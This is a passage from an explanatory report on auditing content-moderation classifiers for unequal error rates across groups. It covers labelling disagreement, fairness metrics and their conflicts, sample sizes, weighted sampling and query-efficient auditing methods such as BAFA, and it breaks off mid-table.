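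Labels that combine several rules can hide failures on one of them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates a rule against offensive wording from a rule against harmful intent. A swear-filled rant about the weather breaks only the first. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 92 percent of violations under the dataset's original, combined labels. Under separate rules, it caught 94 percent of the wording violations but only 33 percent of the intent violations. The separate labels are based on scores from an older LLM, so these figures are approximate.

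Annotators disagree even when they apply the same rule, and their backgrounds affect how they label posts. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators who held more racist views tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in posts written in African American English. In the 2019 study, telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also found that demographics influenced how paid annotators labelled harmful posts about American elections. Disagreement is often greatest near the boundary a rule has to set. In HateXplain, 42.6 percent of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026).

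Most datasets settle such disagreements by majority vote and discard the individual votes, but Bazaid and Zubiaga kept them. Three native speakers judged each of the 6,731 comments and disagreed on 34 percent. Measured against the majority label, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the task were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of the disputed comments, compared with 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous ones.

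The model's apparent accuracy also depended on which annotator's labels were used to measure it. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of two annotators 83 to 85 percent of the time and those of the third 73 percent of the time. The third annotator labeled 35 percent of the comments sexist, compared with 53 to 54 percent for the other two. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference, because every annotator in the study scored at least 95 percent on clear-cut control comments. Each panel had two men and one woman, so a majority could label a comment acceptable even if the only woman objected.

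Labels from the affected group avoid that problem, but members of a group often disagree, so one or two annotators cannot represent a community. Chance and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all their questions, agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women.

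LLMs are a cheaper source of labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a majority vote among different LLMs exceeded the level of agreement between human annotators. But different LLMs can make the same mistake. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs' labels diverged from human ones along demographic lines, and that larger models tended to be more confident when their answer matched no human annotator's.

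The choice of labels can change an audit's result a great deal. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts that contain a reclaimed slur. If outsiders call 80 of them hateful and members of the group call 30 hateful, the classifier has made 20 false positives by the outsiders' labels and 70 by the members' labels. An audit should keep the individual votes and report the disparity under several sets of labels, such as those of policy specialists, a mixed panel and the affected group. A disparity that appears under every set probably comes from the classifier, while one that appears under only one set may mainly reflect disagreement about the rule.

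Reporting errors separately for posts on which all annotators agreed also helps, because those errors are the hardest to excuse. For example, Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 35 comments about religion or modesty that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged as sexist but the smaller models had not. All three annotators had labelled 23 of them not sexist.

### The formulas

The table compares groups g and h. "Outside g" means all other posts in the test set. AUC is the probability that a random violating post outscores a random acceptable one.

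| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate gap | FPR(g) − FPR(h), where FPR = acceptable posts flagged ÷ all acceptable posts | Missed violations; other thresholds |
| False negative rate gap | FNR(g) − FNR(h), where FNR = violating posts not flagged ÷ all violating posts | Wrongful flags; other thresholds |
| Subgroup AUC | Probability that a violating post in g outscores an acceptable post in g | A shift in all of g's scores |
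| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Probability that a violating post outside g outscores an acceptable post in g | g's violating posts; small shifts |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Probability that a violating post in g outscores an acceptable post outside g | g's acceptable posts; small shifts |
| AUC gap | Subgroup AUC(g) − subgroup AUC(h) | A shift in one group's scores |
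| Calibration gap at score s | Share of g's posts scoring s that violate the rule − the same share for h | Unequal error rates |
| Term-swap gap | Average of (score with a term for g − score of the same sentence with a term for h) | Dialect, reclaimed slurs, and hate that names no group |

The first two measures are closest to what users experience because they describe decisions at the threshold the company uses. When there are many groups, some researchers add up the gaps between each group's rate and the overall rate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives the formula for one such total, the false positive equality difference, which is the sum over all groups of |FPR(overall) − FPR(g)|. The total does not show which groups are affected or whether their rates are above or below the overall rate. Eight groups that are each 1 point from the overall rate give the same total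 as one group that is 8 points away.

### Equal AUC, unequal false positives

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed the three AUC measures in the table because many services return scores and leave the threshold to the customer. They tested an early version of Perspective on simple template sentences. For sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model was good at separating toxic from harmless sentences within the group. But the BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version.

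The same problem can make an AUC gap of zero misleading. In the invented example below, groups A and B have the same numbers of posts, but every post in group B scores 0.2 higher than its counterpart in group A.

| Score in group A | Score in group B | Acceptable posts in each group | Violating posts in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 |
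| 0.5 | 0.7 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 40 |

Each group has 1,000 acceptable posts and 100 violating posts, which form 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 pairs of one acceptable and one violating post. In each group, the classifier ranks 20 × 20 = 400 of these pairs wrongly, so the AUC is 0.996 in both. At a threshold of 0.45, however, it flags 20 acceptable posts in group A and 100 in group B, which are false positive rates of 2 and 10 percent. It misses 20 percent of the violations in group A and none in group B.

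This barely affects the BPSN AUC for group B, which is 0.97, and the BNSP AUC is 1. Borkan and colleagues proposed the average equality gap as another measure for such shifts. For acceptable posts, it is ½ minus the probability that a random acceptable post from outside the group scores higher than a random acceptable post from the group, with ties counting as half. It is 0 when there is no shift and 0.5 when every acceptable post in the group scores higher than every acceptable post outside it. For group B, it is about 0.45.

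### Calibration and term swaps

A classifier is calibrated for a group if its scores match how often the group's posts break the rule, so that 80 percent of the group's posts that score 0.8 are violations. Calibration matters when human reviewers use the scores to decide what to read first. But it does not make a classifier useful on its own, because a classifier that gave every post its group's average violation rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between posts in the same group. An LLM's stated confidence can also be a poor substitute for a score. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84 percent of its mistakes.

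Term swaps rest on two assumptions, which Hartmann and colleagues state in both of their audits of commercial services. The swap must not change what the sentence implies, and neither term may interact with the rest of the sentence, for example by evoking a stereotype. Short, plain sentences meet these assumptions best, but they are the least like real posts.

Wang and Song applied the method to yes-or-no decisions, using 421 HateCheck sentences that exist in identical form for seven groups. For each group, they calculated:

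excess error = average over all sentences of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

The researchers calculated error rates separately for hateful and harmless sentences. All four LLMs had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95 percent. Even so, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 Preview described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Some current LLMs therefore still have the weakness on posts about women that HateCheck exposed in 2021.

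The pattern was different for false positives. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless items about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. The rest of the excess came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Wrongly removing posts that contain these slurs still harms the people who write them, but swapping group terms cannot measure that harm because other groups have no equivalent word.

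### Why the measures conflict

No realistic classifier can do equally well for two groups on all these measures if the groups have different base rates (the share of posts that violate the rule). Base rates often differ. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset of online comments, 13.7 percent of comments about women were toxic, compared with 28.4 percent of those about gay people.

A classifier can have the same precision and false negative rate for two groups but different false positive rates. For example, if 1,368 of 10,000 comments about women are toxic, a classifier that misses 20 percent of toxic comments catches 1,094 of them. If 90 percent of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 122 of the 8,632 acceptable comments, or 1.4 percent. If 2,838 of 10,000 comments about gay people are toxic, the same precision and false negative rate mean that it catches 2,270 of them and wrongly flags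 252 of the 7,162 acceptable comments. That is a false positive rate of 3.5 percent, 2.5 times the rate for comments about women.

The general formula, which Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending, is:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. If precision and the false negative rate are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or catches nothing.

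Calibration leads to a similar conflict. If a classifier is calibrated for a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let v be the average score of violating posts and a the average score of acceptable ones. Then:

p = p × v + (1 − p) × a

If two groups have the same v and a but different base rates, this equation can hold for both only if v = 1 and a = 0, which means the classifier is perfect. When base rates differ, any real classifier that is calibrated for both groups must therefore give acceptable posts, violating posts or both a different average score in each group. The error rates could still match at one threshold, but only by coincidence.

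### Choosing the main measure in advance

Because the measures conflict, an auditor who picks one after seeing the results can often find a disparity or avoid finding one. A company can likewise respond to a complaint about wrongful removals by showing equal precision across groups, and both sides' figures may be correct. The auditor should therefore choose a main measure before the test, based on the harm in question.

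If people complain that a platform silences them, the main measure should be the false positive rate gap between author groups at the deployed threshold. If they complain that it ignores abuse against them, the main measure should be the false negative rate gap between target groups. In both cases, the auditor should publish the other error rate as well. For a service whose customers set their own thresholds, the AUC gap is a reasonable main measure if the auditor also publishes the BPSN and BNSP AUCs and the average equality gaps. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues chose the AUC gap for such services and developed a method to estimate it with few queries, but the method assumes that the auditor already knows the correct labels and groups.

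A written commitment can be as short as this: "We will compare the false positive rates for acceptable posts in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic at the company's current threshold. Native speakers trained on the company's policy will label the posts, and a difference of 2 percentage points or more will count as a finding."

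## How much data does an audit need, and where in the system should it test?

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs enough acceptable posts and enough violating posts about each group. Even thousands of labelled posts can include too few of one kind. The false positive rate is calculated only from acceptable posts, and the false negative rate only from violating ones. If an auditor labels 1,000 posts about a group and 900 of them violate the rule, the group's false positive rate is calculated from the other 100, so one more wrongful flag raises it by a percentage point.

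### How many items one comparison needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of items. If both groups supply the same number n, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

r₁ and r₂ are the error rates the auditor expects in the two groups. n is the number of acceptable items for false positive rates, and the number of violating items for false negative rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so the test would report a difference 5 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five.

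For rates of 5 and 8 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 items per group, though other goals require more.

| What the auditor wants to show | Items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% differs from 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% differs from 7% | 2,210 |
| 5% differs from 6% | 8,160 |
| The gap exceeds 2 points, when the true rates are 5% and 8% | 9,500 |

The last row applies to an auditor who has promised to report only gaps of 2 points or more. Showing that a 3-point gap is larger than 2 points takes much more data than showing that it is larger than zero, because the test has to detect a difference of 1 point instead of 3.

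Singh and colleagues also show that the most efficient design takes more items from the group whose results vary more. For rates of 5 and 8 percent, this saves only about 25 items out of 2,110. A shortage of items in one group is more serious. If the group with the 8 percent rate has fewer than about 640 acceptable items, the test cannot reach 80 percent power, however many items come from the other group.

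### Testing many groups at once

Each additional comparison increases the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor ran ten independent tests at the 5 percent level on a classifier with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups each compared with one reference group, the level for each test becomes 0.5 percent, and telling 5 from 8 percent takes about 1,790 acceptable items per group instead of 1,060. Including the reference group, the audit needs about 19,700 acceptable items, compared with 2,120 for a single comparison. Comparing all ten groups with one another takes 45 tests and requires about 2,260 items per group.

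*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an audit flags. The procedure uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024 for five groups and values above 0.05 for the rest. The auditor sorts them and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015, and so on. The fifth is the last one below its limit, so the auditor flags all five groups. Bonferroni would flag only one.

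If no group has a real disparity, every flag is a false alarm. The false flagging rate is then the chance of flagging at least one group, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. The procedure therefore still limits the risk of wrongly flagging a classifier that has no disparities. It suits an audit that screens many groups for closer study, while Bonferroni is safer if each flag will become a public accusation.

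Neither correction works if the auditor searches the data for the worst-treated group and then reports only that test. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest splitting the data when there are too many possible groups to list. The auditor looks for suspicious groups in one part and tests them in the other.

### Rare violations

False negative rates take many more labelled posts to measure than false positive rates, because most posts are acceptable. If one post in a thousand is hateful, an audit has to label about a million random posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. Distinguishing a false negative rate of 5 percent from one of 8 percent would take more than a million labelled posts for each group.

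Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022 for *HateDay*, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful. The Indian sample contained 430 hateful tweets and the Kenyan sample only 31. If a classifier missed 10 of those 31, its false negative rate would be 32 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 50 percent. At the same rate, the interval for the Indian sample would be 28 to 37 percent.

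*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) described even rarer violations, with only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 breaking some Facebook policies. The company labelled about 1,000 items per policy each day, and on many days it found no violations even though it chose the items carefully. An estimate of zero would have been misleading, so Facebook reported an upper bound on the violation rate.

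Auditors can find more violations by labelling only posts that contain suspicious words or get high scores, but such a sample does not resemble the posts on the platform as a whole. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) found that 0.16 percent of 30,000 random Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 50 percent of about 2,000 high-scoring tweets. Models reached an average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) of 83 to 90 percent on selected data and 34 percent on random tweets.

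### Sampling by score and weighting back

An auditor can sample high-scoring posts more heavily without this distortion by recording each post's probability of selection, π. Each labelled post then counts 1/π times, because it stands for that many posts on the platform. The estimator is:

estimated false negative rate = (sum of 1/π over labelled violating posts that the classifier did not flag) ÷ (sum of 1/π over all labelled violating posts)

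In the invented example below, a group has a million posts, 1,000 of them hateful, and the classifier flags posts that score 0.9 or more.

| Score | Posts | Posts labelled | Hateful posts found | Weight (1/π) | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Below 0.3 | 980,000 | 9,800 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

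The estimated false negative rate is (200 + 200) ÷ 1,000, or 40 percent. The auditor labelled 12,200 posts and found 322 hateful ones. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 12.

The bottom row makes the estimate less reliable because two hateful posts in the sample represent 200. By chance, about 14 percent of such samples would contain no hateful posts from that band, which would lower the estimate to 25 percent. Four hateful posts would raise it to 50 percent.

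Real classifiers can leave far more hate at low scores than this example does. Tonneau and colleagues found that, for most of the languages and countries in HateDay, the top-scoring 1 percent of tweets contained only 20 to 40 percent of the hate. They tested models that were publicly available in 2024, and companies' private models may do better. Political hate was overrepresented outside the top 1 percent in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in 7.

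This is a particular problem for comparing groups. If a classifier does not recognise the abuse that one group receives, most of that abuse gets low scores, where the auditor labels the smallest share of posts. The false negative rate is then least certain for the group that the classifier protects worst. An auditor who skipped low-scoring posts would not count those misses at all. Every post therefore needs some chance of selection, and the auditor can also use other classifiers' scores to choose posts. NaijaHate combined high-scoring tweets from ten models.

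*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted sampling Pinterest uses every day to estimate what share of views goes to violating content. The company selects items with a probability based on their views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

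Sampling high-scoring items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. When they raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. They monitor this risk with the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights), which in that extreme case was about 100 for the 10,000 labels.

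### When more labels do not help

Pinterest can collect 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each policy area because a large language model does most of the labelling. But a larger sample does not correct labelling errors, which matter most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of content violates policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable content, about half of the flagged items are acceptable.

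The same error rate would badly distort the estimate in the example above. Suppose the labeller catches every hateful post but mislabels one acceptable post in a thousand as hateful. Among the 9,800 labelled posts with low scores, it would make about 10 such mistakes, which would count as 980 hateful posts after weighting. The estimated false negative rate would rise from 40 to 70 percent. Only about 12 posts in that band would be labelled hateful, so experts could recheck all of them. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate moves suddenly, asking policy specialists to review the apparent violations that most affect the result.

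### A video classifier tested at three stages

Several pieces of software process a video before a classifier decides whether to flag it, and any of them can treat groups differently. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt MTikGuard and tested it at three stages. MTikGuard is a published research classifier, separate from TikTok's own moderation system, that detects TikTok clips unsuitable for children.

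MTikGuard takes frames from the clip, transcribes the speech and reads any on-screen text. It joins the two texts and cuts the result to 64 word pieces (words or fragments of words). One model encodes the frames and another encodes the text, and a final layer combines the two to label the clip as safe, adult, harmful or suicide-related. For the audit, the researchers counted any label except safe as a flag. They compared 790 test clips by language, with a separate group for clips whose language the software could not identify.

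| Language | Acceptable clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate (95% interval) | Violating clips | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% (6.0–15.9) | 340 | 16 | 4.7% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% (3.4–20.3) | 188 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Unidentified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% (4.7–44.8) | 62 | 0 | 0.0% |

The largest false positive gap was 7.97 percentage points, between unidentified clips (2 errors in 12) and English clips (4 in 46), and it was not significant (p = 0.59). With one error fewer, the unidentified group's rate would have been 8.3 percent, slightly below the English rate of 8.7 percent. The largest false negative gap, 4.71 points between Vietnamese and unidentified clips, was not significant either (p = 0.15). In a simulation, the false positive comparison had a power of only about 11 percent. By the formula above, detecting a difference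 between rates of 8.7 and 16.7 percent would take about 270 acceptable clips in each group. Three quarters of the test clips were violating, so they could not be used to measure false positives.

At the representation stage, the researchers tested whether a simple model could identify a clip's language group from the classifier's internal encodings. The model scored 0.71 Macro-F1 on the text encoding, compared with 0.30 with shuffled group labels (p ≤ 0.02). It scored 0.34 on the video encoding, compared with 0.33 with shuffled labels. The text result is weak evidence of unfairness, because a model that reads Vietnamese and English text can be expected to represent them differently.

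They also removed one input at a time to see which one caused the gap in decisions. Removing either the speech or the on-screen text changed no group's error rate by more than about 2 points. Removing the video eliminated the gap, but only because the classifier then flagged every clip.

The clearest difference appeared at the input stage. The 64-piece limit applied to every language, but the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4 percent of its text, compared with 76.2 percent for the median English clip. This difference was narrowly significant after a correction for four tests (adjusted p = 0.042). Vietnamese also needed 6.9 percent more word pieces per character (adjusted p = 0.001). The share of clips that exceeded the limit did not differ significantly (66.8 percent for Vietnamese and 62.0 percent for English).

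Subasi and Chudziak attribute the lost text to how the software splits Vietnamese words. They treat the two languages as having equal amounts of text because the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). But splitting Vietnamese into 6.9 percent more pieces would reduce a share of 76.2 percent only to about 71 percent, not to 57.4 percent. Most of the difference probably arose because the Vietnamese clips in this sample had more text.

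The study also did not show that the limit changes any decision, because the researchers did not retrain the classifier with a longer limit. Removing speech or on-screen text had only a small effect, which suggests that the lost words may matter little. The audit covered one classifier, and the researchers reconstructed its data processing because the original processed data were never released. They also used a small transcription model and assigned language groups by automatic detection, so the original system might behave differently.

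Even so, a company could test the input for every upload, because measuring how much text a system discards requires no judgement about which clips break the rule. This test can reveal a cause that is easy to fix, but only a test of the decisions can show whether users in one group experience more mistakes.

### When a test finds no gap

Failing to find a gap in a small group is not evidence that the classifier treats the group equally. A 95 percent interval for the gap in false positive rates between the unidentified and English clips runs from about −9 to +37 percentage points. The classifier could therefore slightly favour the unidentified clips, or it could wrongly flag them several times as often as the English ones.

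Some groups are too small for an audit to detect any disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which a difference can be statistically significant. If a classifier flags 10 percent of all posts, a group with no flagged posts must have at least 35 posts before an audit can show that the classifier treats it more leniently. For small groups, the paper replaces the usual approximation with a Bayesian method that simulates the range of plausible gaps. This method estimates the uncertainty more accurately but does not remove it.

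An auditor can claim equal treatment only if the whole interval for the gap lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing itself might reverse the usual test, so that it has to prove fairness rather than just fail to find unfairness. If both groups have a true false positive rate of 5 percent and the tolerance is 2 points either way, the auditor needs about 2,500 acceptable items per group for an 80 percent chance of showing equality. With fewer items, the audit may show neither a disparity nor equality, and the auditor should then report the result as undecided.

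The first official audits under the DSA often used far smaller samples. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, report that the accounting firm EY typically checked 25 cases when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 40 if it found an exception. Such a sample can reveal that a procedure often fails, but it is much too small for comparing error rates. If 8 percent of a platform's decisions about a group were wrong, about one in eight random samples of 25 would contain no mistakes. The EU's rules require auditors to justify their sample sizes, but Sekwenz and colleagues found the reports varied widely in how much they explained.

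## How can an audit reach an answer with fewer queries?

An outside auditor gets a classifier's answers one query at a time. The simplest approach is to send randomly chosen posts. In active auditing, the auditor instead uses the answers so far to choose the next posts. This can take far fewer queries, but it relies on assumptions about how the classifier treats posts the auditor has not sent.

### Stratified and power sampling

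In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the posts by group and draws at random within each group, so that a small group does not get only a handful of posts by chance. Singh and colleagues base their sample-size formula on this design and suggest a small pilot study to obtain the rough error rates the formula needs. The audit's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

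Power sampling favours posts with scores near 0.5. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues make the chance of choosing a post with score p proportional to [p(1 − p)]^γ, where γ controls how strong the preference is. With γ = 1, a post that scores 0.5 is about five times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.95. They credit the method to a tutorial by Singh and colleagues, but the tutorial uses "power" only in the sense of statistical power and leaves AUC to later work.

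Power sampling, as defined, is impractical for an outside auditor. The score p comes from the audited classifier, so the auditor would have to query every post before deciding which ones to query. A cheaper model's score could replace p. The sample also contains too many borderline posts, which distorts the result unless the auditor reweights the posts. Hartmann and colleagues did not reweight them, so the method's poor results in their tests are weak evidence against a weighted version.

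### Querying where possible classifiers disagree

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) starts from a list of every classifier the company might be using. Each answer from the company's classifier rules out the candidates that would have answered differently, and the remaining candidates form the version space. The auditor then queries a post on which those candidates disagree, because a post on which they all agree would rule out none of them.

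For example, suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 posts from mildest to rudest and knows that the classifier flags everything beyond some unknown point in that order. There are 1,001 possible cut-off points. Querying the middle post of the range still in doubt rules out about half of the remaining points each time, so ten queries are enough to find the cut-off and learn the classifier's decision on all 1,000 posts.

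The auditor can often stop before identifying the classifier, because the goal is only to measure a disparity. Yan and Zhang measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of items that get a positive decision (here, a flag). Measuring this difference requires no labels, but it is not a difference in error rates. After each answer, the auditor finds the largest and smallest disparity among the classifiers that are consistent with the answers so far. If the two differ by no more than 2ε, the auditor can stop, because their midpoint is within ε of the true disparity.

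To choose the next query, the best deterministic method looks ahead at every possible sequence of questions and answers. If V is the version space, the number of queries still needed in the worst case is:

Cost(V) = 0, if the disparities in V differ by at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over posts x of [max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to post x)], otherwise

Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. The calculation is infeasible for realistic lists of classifiers, so they also give a faster randomised method.

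Their approach can also protect an audit against later manipulation. After an audit, a company could switch to a different classifier that gives the same answers on the audited posts. If every classifier in the version space has nearly the same disparity, the switch cannot change the disparity much. A random sample does not give this protection. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor has queried half of the items in a group, but a company with a flexible enough model can still change its decisions on the other half and move the disparity by up to 50 percentage points.

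The main obstacle is that the auditor has to know what kind of model the platform uses. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proved that if a platform's model can fit any data, no manipulation-proof audit strategy can beat random sampling. Using fewer queries therefore depends on the classifier treating similar posts similarly. That is a strong assumption for a large language model, whose decisions can change with a small rewording.

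### How BAFA works

BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which Hartmann and colleagues published in January 2026, estimates the AUC gap, the difference between two groups in how well the classifier ranks violating posts above acceptable ones. It replaces the list of possible classifiers with small language models, which the auditor trains to agree with the scores received from the audited system. These surrogate models are versions of BERT, an early language model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU).

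The auditor starts with a pool of posts whose labels and groups are already known, and then takes these steps:

1. Query a seed set. In the published tests, this was one post for each combination of group and label, or four posts.
2. Consider only surrogates whose scores are within a tolerance λ of every score received so far. The tests used λ = 0.01.
3. Train one surrogate to make the AUC gap as large as possible and another to make it as small as possible, both within that tolerance. Their AUC gaps are the upper and lower bounds.
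4. Score every unqueried post with both surrogates and query the posts on which they differ most. The tests used 16 posts per round and gave extra weight to combinations of group and label that were underrepresented so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until half the distance between the bounds is at most ε, and then report the midpoint.

If s is the score received for a queried post x, and h is a surrogate, the upper bound in step 3 is:

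maximum of AUC gap(h), subject to |h(x) − s| ≤ λ for every queried post

The lower bound is the minimum under the same condition. AUC is hard to optimise directly because it counts correctly ranked pairs and so changes in jumps. BAFA replaces each yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the violating post's score overtakes the acceptable post's score.

The invented example below shows one round with a pool of eight posts. The auditor has queried the first four.

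| Post | Group | Label | Score received | Upper surrogate | Lower surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Violating | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 2 | A | Acceptable | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | B | Violating | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 4 | B | Acceptable | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 5 | A | Violating | – | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | A | Acceptable | – | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
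| 7 | B | Violating | – | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 8 | B | Acceptable | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each group has four pairs, each pairing one violating post with one acceptable post. The upper surrogate ranks all four pairs correctly in group A but only two in group B, so its AUC gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The lower surrogate ranks three pairs correctly in group A and all four in group B, so its gap is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The estimate is the midpoint of the two gaps, 0.125, and it could be off by up to 0.375 in either direction.

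The surrogates differ most on post 6, so the auditor queries it and receives a score of 0.25. The lower surrogate had scored it 0.78, which is far outside the tolerance. If the retrained lower surrogate ranks every pair in both groups correctly and the upper bound stays the same, the interval becomes 0 to 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.25.

### What the two tests found

The first test used about 50,000 comments from the CivilComments dataset and compared comments about Black people with comments about white people. Hartmann and colleagues built the audited system themselves rather than using a real moderation service. They trained HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, on data in which they had deliberately changed many labels, mostly for posts about Black people. This produced a large AUC gap of about 0.14.

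The second test involved predicting occupations rather than moderating content. GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, scored 50,000 short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset for how likely each person was to be a professor. The AUC gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045, and nobody had introduced it deliberately.

Hartmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times. The table shows how many queries each method took before its mean error first fell below 0.02 or 0.05, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. "Surrogates only" uses BAFA's bounds but chooses queries by stratified sampling.

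| Test and target error | BAFA | Surrogates only | Stratified sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 0.02 | 144 (98–190) | 457 (320–594) | 5,956 (1,268–7,652) | 8,436 (7,876–8,836) |
| CivilComments, 0.05 | 80 (58–102) | 137 (102–172) | 452 (164–676) | 932 (484–2,756) |
| Bias in Bios, 0.02 | 340 (248–432) | 512 (380–644) | 1,748 (564–3,060) | 5,396 (516–5,988) |
| Bias in Bios, 0.05 | 148 (108–188) | 210 (158–262) | 212 (4–324) | 356 (4–372) |

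To reach an error of 0.02, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and five times fewer on Bias in Bios. The CivilComments figure is very uncertain. At the low end of the interval for stratified sampling, BAFA would have needed only about nine times fewer. Stratified sampling had a mean error of 0.039 after 1,000 queries, so by the square-root rule it should have reached 0.02 after about 3,800, which would mean BAFA needed about 26 times fewer.

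Most of the saving on CivilComments came from the surrogates rather than from active query selection. Using surrogates with a stratified sample cut queries from 5,956 to 457, and active selection cut them further to 144. A surrogate can score all 50,000 comments after learning from a few hundred answers, whereas ordinary sampling uses only the queried comments. HateBERT is itself a form of BERT, so the surrogates were unusually well suited to imitating it. The smaller saving on Bias in Bios is probably a better guide to how BAFA would perform on a commercial LLM.

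BAFA was also less accurate than stratified sampling early in the second test. The table shows the mean error after a fixed number of queries.

| Test and method | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, BAFA | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| CivilComments, stratified | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0.039 |
| Bias in Bios, BAFA | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
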